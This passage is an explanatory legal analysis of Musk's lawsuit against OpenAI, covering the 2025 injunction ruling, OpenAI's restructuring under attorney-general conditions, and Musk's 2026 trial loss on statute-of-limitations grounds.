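Toberoff wrote that Musk sent his ultimatum after Altman and Brockman proposed turning OpenAI into a for-profit. The full thread, which OpenAI (2024) published on its website that December, shows that Musk had also been negotiating for a for-profit. Nine minutes before Musk's email, Sutskever had written to him on behalf of himself and Brockman, objecting that the structure under discussion could give Musk "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". Musk had told them a week earlier that he would "unequivocally have initial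 control of the company", and Zilis had reported that he wanted 50 to 60 percent of the shares. On September 15, Musk's wealth manager had registered a company called Open Artificial Intelligence Technologies, Inc. Axios' *OpenAI hits back at Elon Musk's lawsuit in court filing* (2024) reported that OpenAI also presented this registration to the court.

Musk doubted the nonprofit structure before OpenAI launched. In November 2015 he wrote to Altman that it was "probably better to have a standard C corp with a parallel nonprofit" (a C corp is an ordinary American company). In July 2017 Brockman reported that Musk had said a nonprofit was right early on but might not be any longer.

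Musk's for-profit plans make it hard to believe that nonprofit status had been a fixed condition of his gifts since 2015. He may still have placed that condition on his later gifts, since a donor can try to start a company, fail, and then decide to give only to a nonprofit. Musk also wrote in the same thread that the earlier for-profit proposal was "no longer on the table". But when Brockman reassured him in January 2018, he did not promise that OpenAI would stay a nonprofit, only that it must "try our best to remain a non-profit".

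OpenAI also says it sent Musk an advance copy of its 2019 announcement of the capped-profit company, and that he asked only for a statement that he had no financial interest in it. He kept donating after that, which suggests he was willing to accept a for-profit arm. It doesn't show that he accepted the 2024 plan, because the nonprofit controlled the capped-profit company in 2019.

### The ruling, factor by factor

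Gonzalez Rogers first considered whether Musk was likely to succeed. She noted that no contract or gift document existed apart from the emails. She disagreed with OpenAI's argument that there was no evidence its founders had sought Musk's donations on these terms, and called the emails "highly suggestive". But she also pointed to evidence that Musk had considered turning OpenAI into a for-profit himself, citing an exhibit that his own lawyers had attached to the amended complaint. She concluded that the question was a toss-up and that the emails did not meet the "high burden" for a preliminary injunction.

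She wrote that the other three factors were "derivative of, and dependent on, the first", so she considered each one assuming that a trust existed.

On the public interest, she considered the purpose stated in OpenAI's certificates of incorporation, which is to fund the research, development and distribution of AI technology that "will benefit the public". She accepted that an injunction would benefit the public to the extent that the conversion put this work at risk, but she did not find that the conversion would do so. A charity that had a large shareholding but no control could arguably still pay for a great deal of AI research, so the certificates alone don't settle whether OpenAI could give up control.

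The judge wrote that the balance of equities would "certainly tip towards plaintiffs" if OpenAI were breaching a trust. Altman and Brockman had disclaimed any intent to use OpenAI to enrich themselves, so she saw nothing unfair in keeping its corporate form unchanged, provided the case moved quickly.

The judge's reasoning on irreparable harm is harder to follow. At the hearing, Toberoff said OpenAI had used tax-subsidised donations to develop technology, moved it into for-profit companies, and gained an unfair advantage over competitors. She asked whether he meant that people should not be able to take a tax deduction for a nonprofit and then convert the money to for-profit use. He agreed, and she accepted this as "significant and irreparable harm". But that harm falls on taxpayers rather than Musk, and money can usually make up for lost tax.

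Toberoff had made a better argument in his written motion, which was that a court could not easily undo the conversion once new investors had bought in. He gave the example of Sunwest Management, a collapsed $1.2 billion business with 1,200 investors, which took a federal court in Oregon nearly ten years and $155 million to unwind. OpenAI had fewer investors at the time, but it could gain many more by selling shares to the public. Gonzalez Rogers did not discuss this argument.

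### Why wasn't a toss-up enough?

At the start of her order, the judge set out the Ninth Circuit's looser "serious questions" test alongside the ordinary one. She quoted a minimum that applies in every case, "a fair chance of success on the merits" or questions serious enough to need litigation. A claim that had roughly even odds and that she thought deserved an early trial would seem to meet that minimum, but she never explained why it didn't satisfy the looser test.

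The explanation has to be inferred from the rest of the order. The judge probably did not think the hardships tipped *sharply* towards Musk, as the looser test requires. She wrote that they would "certainly" tip his way, but only if a trust existed, and she thought the chance of that was no better than even.

If this was her reasoning, it is open to challenge. As Toberoff pointed out in his motion, courts weigh hardship by comparing the harm from wrongly refusing an injunction with the harm from wrongly granting one. The first harm is measured on the assumption that the plaintiff is right. Discounting it because he might be wrong counts the same doubt twice and leaves little use for the looser test.

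The judge may also have had practical reasons. Musk wanted to stop any step "tending to have the effect" of furthering the conversion, and she had complained at the hearing about having to run OpenAI's business. An early trial would protect the charity with less burden if it came before the conversion was complete. Musk's behaviour after the hearing also gave her a reason to doubt that he needed protection.

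### Musk's offer to buy the assets

On February 10, 2025, six days after the hearing, Musk and a group of investors, including Valor Equity Partners, Vy Capital and 8VC, offered to buy OpenAI's assets. They offered $97.375 billion in cash and set a deadline of May 10, according to *Read the full letter of intent Elon Musk’s lawyer sent to OpenAI* (Mathews, 2025). Altman rejected the offer on social media the same day.

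OpenAI asked the judge to admit the letter as evidence, arguing that Musk could not claim the charity's assets must stay where they were while he was trying to buy them. Musk's lawyers called the letter "entirely irrelevant". Fortune (2025) reported that they had already told the court he would withdraw the offer if OpenAI's board halted the conversion and took the "for sale" sign off its assets.

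In a footnote, Gonzalez Rogers granted OpenAI's request but called it moot because Musk had already failed to meet his burden. (Local News Matters reported that she had denied the request.) She added that the offer "does undermine the claim of irreparable harm".

Her remark is partly fair. Musk had asked her to bar any transfer of material assets, then proposed that his own group buy them all, and by naming a price he implied that money could compensate the charity. But the offer, like his promise to withdraw it, is also consistent with the narrower position that OpenAI should not sell the assets but must get full value if it does. The offer may have hurt OpenAI more outside the courtroom. Meyer noted that the attorneys general could now object to any restructuring that left the nonprofit with less than $97.4 billion.

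### How people read the ruling

Both sides welcomed the ruling. OpenAI (2025) presented it as a plain defeat for Musk and stressed that the judge had thrown out some of his claims entirely. According to Fortune (2025), Toberoff told reporters he was glad the judge had offered an early trial.

OpenAI reported the result correctly but left out the toss-up. It also said that no nonprofit "conversion" was "in the cards", because the nonprofit would survive and hold a significant stake in a new public-benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. OpenAI thus answered the charge that the charity itself would become a business, but did not address whether the charity would keep control.

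Several legal scholars thought Musk had done better than the headlines suggested. Joseph Grundfest, an emeritus professor at Stanford Law School, told Local News Matters that the judge saw "potential merit" in the claim but needed more evidence. In his reading, she thought "there might well be a charitable trust" and a serious flaw in the conversion plan. Michael Dorff, who heads a business law institute at UCLA, told the journalist Garrison Lovely that the ruling was "a big win" for Musk. Dorff argued that a charity may change its purpose only when the original one is defunct, and that OpenAI's was not.

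Dorff's argument about purpose is serious, but Gonzalez Rogers did not rule on it. The claim before her depended on what Musk and the founders had agreed, while Dorff's argument would apply even if Musk had never donated to OpenAI. Kohli Tewari, who was more sceptical of Musk's claim, compared him to a parent who cannot choose a grown child's career, and said a donor without a binding contract cannot stop a nonprofit from converting.

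Some commentators went further than Grundfest and thought standing was Musk's only real obstacle. They read the judge as believing that the conversion was probably unlawful but doubting that Musk had standing to challenge it. If they were right, an attorney general, who clearly has standing, could bring the same case and probably win.

Footnote 11 of the order contradicts this. OpenAI had challenged Musk's standing, and Gonzalez Rogers found it "sufficient as a settlor", the person who creates a trust, for the purposes of this motion. She knew that legal authorities disagreed about whether a settlor can sue, and followed what she called the "modern trend" towards allowing it. She also refused to dismiss the claim for lack of standing. But she doubted whether a trust existed, which is the substance of Musk's claim.

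Whether Musk had standing and whether his donations created a trust are overlapping questions. Meyer wrote that Musk would have no standing if the donations had not created a trust, and he cannot be the settlor of a trust that doesn't exist. But he would then lose because OpenAI had broken no duty to him, not because he was the wrong person to enforce one. The judge's favourable remarks about the public interest and the equities all depended on the donations having created a trust. Grundfest's reading, that the judge thought Musk might be right and wanted a trial to find out, fits the order best. Law360 reported that she had already said at the February hearing that "something is going to trial in this case".

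### The self-dealing request

Musk and Zilis made the fourth request on behalf of OpenAI, Inc. rather than for themselves. California law restricts self-dealing, which it defines as a transaction between a charity and a business in which one of the charity's directors has a material financial interest, unless an exception applies. Toberoff accused Altman of a series of such deals:

- **Rain AI:** in 2019 OpenAI agreed to buy $51 million worth of computer chips from this company, in which Altman had a stake.
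- **Stripe:** in March 2023 OpenAI chose this company, another of Altman's investments, to process its payments.
- **Reddit:** in May 2024 OpenAI agreed to pay for Reddit's content, and Altman's Reddit shares allegedly rose by hundreds of millions of dollars.
- **Helion Energy:** OpenAI was allegedly preparing to buy large amounts of electricity from this company, in which Altman also had a stake.

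He also counted OpenAI's for-profit companies and the conversion itself as self-dealing, because Altman allegedly had, or would get, a financial interest in them.

The deals raise an obvious conflict of interest, but the statute covers only transactions in which the charity is a party. Toberoff's motion used "OpenAI" to mean the nonprofit and all its companies, so his list does not show that OpenAI, Inc. itself made the deals with Rain AI, Stripe or Reddit. By 2023 most of the business was in the for-profit companies.

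Gonzalez Rogers did not reach that problem. With the attorney general joined to the case, the statute allows a suit by the charity itself, a member, a director, an officer or someone with the attorney general's permission. Musk and Zilis had asked for permission and received no answer. They were not directors or officers, so they had to qualify as members.

Toberoff argued that former members could sue too. The law requires a plaintiff to allege that he or she "was a member at the time of the transaction", and he read the past tense as including people who had since left. He also cited *Turner v. Victoria* (2023), in which the California Supreme Court let a nonprofit's director continue a suit after losing her seat. The court also mentioned a legal treatise that would go further and allow some former directors to sue.

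The judge answered in one sentence that past membership was "insufficient as a matter of law". She did not discuss *Turner*, but it would have given Musk and Zilis weak support because the director in that case was still in office when she sued. Musk had left more than six years before his first federal complaint, and Zilis had left in March 2023. A simpler explanation for the past tense is that it stops people from joining a charity to sue over old transactions, which does not imply that those who have left can still sue.

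Even on Toberoff's reading, Musk and Zilis could have challenged only some of the deals. Zilis was still a member when OpenAI allegedly chose Stripe, but left about nine days later. Toberoff conceded that neither appeared to have ordinary standing to challenge the Reddit deal, which came after both had left.

Gonzalez Rogers denied the request and dismissed the self-dealing claim without deciding whether any of the deals was improper. OpenAI later cited this part of the order to argue that Musk could not seek remedies on the nonprofit's behalf.

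## What happened to the lawsuit and the conversion after the injunction was denied?

At the end of her March 2025 order, Gonzalez Rogers offered to hold a trial in the fall of 2025 on the conversion claim, and perhaps on the related contract claims, if all the other claims were postponed. She thought the full case was unlikely to be ready before 2027 or 2028, and she was concerned about the "potential for harm if a conversion contrary to law occurred".

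Musk's lawyer said they intended to accept the judge's offer of an expedited trial, according to Law360's *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity*. In mid-March the two sides jointly proposed a trial in December 2025. Law360's *OpenAI And Musk Get 2026 Trial Date, Likely Sans Microsoft* reported that the judge chose March 2026 and stayed the antitrust claims. The trial was later moved from March 16 to March 30, and then to late April. By that time OpenAI had restructured, though not in the way Musk had tried to stop.

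### How the case narrowed in 2025

In April 2025 California Attorney General Bonta declined to join Musk's suit. His office wrote that it did not see how the suit served the state's public interest. The refusal was not an endorsement of the conversion, which his office was already examining separately.

The same month, twelve former OpenAI employees, represented by the Harvard law professor Lawrence Lessig, asked to file a brief. They argued that OpenAI was abandoning its nonprofit origins and that its mission depended on the nonprofit's control. One called Altman "a person of low integrity" who had misled staff about lifetime agreements not to criticise the company. The former employees could not show what Altman had promised Musk, but they had no competing AI company, so OpenAI could not dismiss their objection as a rival's tactic.

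OpenAI countersued, also in April, accusing Musk of a "years-long harassment campaign" through press statements, social media posts, legal claims and "a sham bid for OpenAI's assets". Arab News' *Musk’s bid to dismiss OpenAI’s harassment claims denied in court* reported that Gonzalez Rogers refused to dismiss the countersuit that August. Later that month, a magistrate judge handling pretrial disputes ruled that OpenAI had to wait before seeking more evidence about the bid, according to the case chronology in Law360's *Musk v. Altman et al*.

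On May 1, 2025, Gonzalez Rogers dismissed Musk's own claims for false advertising and breach of fiduciary duty (the duty to act loyally for someone else's benefit). She let his claims for fraud and unjust enrichment go forward. Unjust enrichment means that the defendants hold a benefit they cannot fairly keep. The charitable trust claim had already survived in March, when she accepted that Musk could sue as a donor.

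Musk's side filed a second amended complaint on May 22. OpenAI's October motion to avoid a trial named only Musk and xAI as the plaintiffs in that version (OpenAI, 2025). Zilis, who had sued only on behalf of OpenAI, Inc., was no longer a plaintiff. OpenAI challenged four counts in the motion: breach of charitable trust, fraud, unjust enrichment, and constructive fraud, which is a misleading breach of a duty of trust that does not require intent to deceive.

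### OpenAI keeps the nonprofit in control

On May 5, 2025, four days after the judge's ruling, OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would stay in control, contrary to its earlier plan. The for-profit arm would still become a public benefit corporation, and investors would hold ordinary shares instead of capped returns, which made it easier to raise money. Toberoff said the same day that Musk's suit would continue.

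OpenAI completed the restructuring on October 28, 2025. The nonprofit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, received 26 percent of the new company, OpenAI Group PBC. Microsoft received about 27 percent, and employees and other investors held the remaining 47 percent. Despite its minority stake, the Foundation controlled the company through a special right to choose the directors.

The attorneys general of Delaware, where OpenAI, Inc. was incorporated, and of California, where it operated, both agreed not to oppose the plan. In return, OpenAI accepted several conditions:

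- The Foundation alone appoints the company's directors, and it can remove them.
- On safety and security questions, those directors may consider only OpenAI's mission, and not the financial interests of shareholders.
- The Foundation's safety and security committee can require precautions, including halting the release of a model.
- Within a year, at least two of the Foundation's directors, including the chair of that committee, must have no seat on the company's board.
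- OpenAI must give the attorneys general advance notice of significant changes to its governance.

OpenAI also promised Bonta that it would remain in California.

These conditions protect the charity's control over the company more firmly than its independence from it. Nearly all the Foundation's directors also sat on the company's board, and the attorneys general asked for only two who did not. If the interests of the charity and the company diverged, mostly the same people would decide for both. The safety committee is the main exception, because its chair sits only on the Foundation's board.

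The charity also received shares whose value rose with OpenAI's valuation, replacing its old claim to whatever profit remained after investors reached their caps. Musk's lawyers had called that leftover profit a remote prospect. At the 2026 trial, the defence valued the stake at roughly $200 billion, about twice what Musk's group had offered for all of OpenAI's assets in February 2025.

### Did the lawsuit change the plan?

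OpenAI's chairman, Bret Taylor, said the board had decided to keep the nonprofit in control after hearing from civic leaders and talking to the two attorneys general. He did not credit Musk. OpenAI had a reason not to, since it was suing him, but Taylor's explanation is still plausible because the attorneys general, unlike Musk, had undisputed standing to challenge the conversion in court. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, had told Gonzalez Rogers in December 2024 that she was reviewing the plan.

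The evidence for Musk's influence is circumstantial. In the March ruling, the judge had called his charitable trust claim a toss-up, and the ruling led to an early trial date. His $97.4 billion bid had put a price on OpenAI's assets. The ruling and the bid would have given the attorneys general more leverage, and they gave investors a reason to prefer a less contested plan.

The timing of the May 1 ruling is weak evidence that it caused the board's decision. The board was probably already close to deciding, because four days is very little time to redesign a company and discuss the result with two states. Most likely, the attorneys general forced the change and Musk's suit added to the pressure on OpenAI, though how much is unknown. In September 2025 the magistrate judge ordered OpenAI to give Musk key planning documents about the restructuring, but the trial focused on much older events.

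### From 26 claims to two

In its October motion, OpenAI argued that it had never promised Musk to remain a nonprofit and that he had given his money without conditions. Gonzalez Rogers rejected the motion in January 2026, though she still thought the evidence on the charitable trust was unclear, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk*. A judge can end a claim without a trial only if no reasonable jury could find for the other side, so evidence too weak for an injunction could still be enough to get Musk to trial. Gonzalez Rogers also narrowed the claims against Microsoft, leaving it accused of aiding a breach of trust.

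Musk changed his demands in April. He asked that any damages go to OpenAI's charity, and that the court remove Altman and undo the for-profit structure. Daily Journal's *Judge closes Musk-OpenAI hearing, signals possible split trial ahead* (2026) reported the defendants' complaint that the changes disrupted their preparations. Giving the money to the charity fit Musk's original grievance better than keeping it, and weakened the charge that he was suing for his own gain. But his company xAI would still benefit from a court-ordered upheaval at OpenAI.

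On April 24, three days before jury selection, the judge let Musk drop his fraud claims to "streamline" the case. That left two of the 26 claims from November 2024, breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment, with as much as $134 billion at stake, according to Fortune (2026). She had also decided to try liability first and remedies later, if necessary. The jury would only advise her, according to Daily Journal's *Musk's case against OpenAI to proceed in bifurcated trial*, and she would make the final decision.

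### What the jury heard

Musk's lawyers had better evidence of his intentions than they had in 2024. In text messages from 2015, Altman asked Musk for $30 million over five years. Musk replied that governance was "critical", because he did not want to fund something that went in the wrong direction. Weeks later Altman described his plan for a "pure play" nonprofit. This exchange ties the money to the nonprofit structure more directly than most of the founding emails do. But it contains no promise that the structure would never change, and the defence argued that Musk's donations were not specific enough to create a trust.

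Musk's lawyers also used Altman's outside investments as evidence that he no longer served the charity's mission, although the judge had dismissed the self-dealing claim a year earlier. They pointed to stakes worth more than $1.65 billion in companies such as Helion Energy and the chip maker Cerebras, which had made multibillion-dollar deals with OpenAI.

Gonzalez Rogers kept the safety allegations from the November 2024 complaint almost entirely out of the trial. When Musk's lawyer asked what Stuart Russell, a computer scientist and expert witness, could discuss, she said existential risk was outside the trial's scope. She repeatedly stopped both sides from offering evidence on AI safety and would not let the lawyers answer jurors' questions about it, according to Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* (2026). She said a federal court might one day hold a trial about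 AI harming humanity, but "that is not this trial". With the jury out of the room, she also said it was ironic that Musk was building a for-profit AI company "in the exact space".

Her decision followed from Musk's claims, none of which accused OpenAI of making unsafe AI. Evidence of AI's dangers might have led jurors to punish OpenAI for something Musk had not sued over.

### Why Musk lost

A statute of limitations limits how long a plaintiff has to sue, often counting from when the plaintiff knew, or should have known, of the wrong. Musk had three years for breach of charitable trust and two for unjust enrichment. He filed his first federal complaint on August 5, 2024, so the cut-off dates were August 5, 2021 and August 5, 2022, respectively. He added Microsoft only in the November amendment, so the cut-off for the claim against it was November 14, 2021, a date the technology site devtake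 also gave.

Musk testified that his suspicions grew in three phases. He said he realised that Altman and Brockman had breached the trust only in late 2022, when he learned of Microsoft's $10 billion investment. That date would have made all his claims timely. But he had seen much of the evidence for his case years earlier. The Ringer (2026) noted that old tweets, emails and term sheets suggested he already believed OpenAI had left its nonprofit roots. In September 2020, after Microsoft obtained its exclusive licence, he wrote on Twitter that OpenAI was "essentially captured by Microsoft".

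On May 18, 2026, after less than two hours of deliberation, the nine jurors unanimously found that Musk had sued too late on both claims. His lawyers could argue that a suspicion in 2020 was not yet knowledge of a breach, and that the Microsoft deal was a much larger step than any before it, but the jury did not accept this. The jurors did not decide whether Musk's gifts had created a trust, whether Microsoft had helped breach it, or whether Musk's own conduct should count against him.

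Gonzalez Rogers immediately accepted the jury's finding and dismissed the claims from the bench, including the one against Microsoft. She said that a short written ruling would follow, and that she had been ready to dismiss "on the spot" because "a substantial amount of evidence" supported the jury's view.

### The appeal and the antitrust claims

Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, calling the verdict a decision "on a calendar technicality". He was right that nobody had ruled on the merits. But to win, he has to overturn a finding about what he knew and when, and appeals courts rarely reverse findings of fact. The judge suggested that this would make his appeal difficult, according to the Reuters report carried in Slashdot's *Elon Musk Loses Lawsuit Against OpenAI*.

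The advisory jury complicates Musk's appeal. Shari Diamond, a Northwestern University law professor, told Bloomberg Law (*Rare Advisory Jury May Complicate Musk Appeal*, 2026) that such a verdict technically has "no standing" with a higher court. The Ninth Circuit would therefore review the judge's own decision. Musk probably has a better chance with a legal argument, such as that the judge applied the wrong rule for when the limitations period began. His lawyers were preparing the appeal in May, but it is unclear whether they have filed it.

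The stayed antitrust claims were still pending after the charity claims ended. On July 1, 2026, Gonzalez Rogers appointed R. David Proctor, a senior federal judge in Alabama, to mediate them, along with any counterclaims and everything else that had not reached final judgment, according to MLex's *US judge appoints mediator for antitrust claims in Musk dispute against OpenAI* (2026). Mediation is a supervised attempt to settle, so his appointment doesn't indicate how strong the claims are.

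The antitrust claims look unlikely to succeed. After the verdict, the judge said the trial had shown "there is a lot of competition in this particular industry" (Swift, 2026, *Following OpenAI win over Musk, doubts remain about US antitrust claims*). Swift and Wilts (2026), in *Musk turns to antitrust claims over OpenAI-Microsoft alliance after charity loss*, reported that Musk had won an order that could lead the court to consider the claims, but doubted that they would get far. Competition in the industry makes it harder for xAI to show that a boycott did it much harm, though it doesn't rule out a boycott claim, particularly under the per se rule.

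The table shows what became of the four requests in Musk's November 2024 motion.

| Request | Ruling, March 2025 | Main ground | Later fate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop the investor restriction | Denied | Too little evidence of a boycott or of irreparable harm to xAI | Claim stayed in 2025; in mediation from July 2026 |
| Bar interlocking directorates and use of information gained through them | Denied | No standing, because Hoffman and Templeton had already left OpenAI's board | Claim dismissed in the same order |
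| Freeze the conversion and transfers of assets | Denied | A "toss-up" whether Musk's gifts created a charitable trust | OpenAI kept nonprofit control and restructured in October 2025; Musk lost at trial in May 2026 because he sued too late, and said he would appeal |
| Stop self-dealing | Denied | No standing, because Musk and Zilis were no longer members of OpenAI, Inc. | Claim dismissed in the same order |
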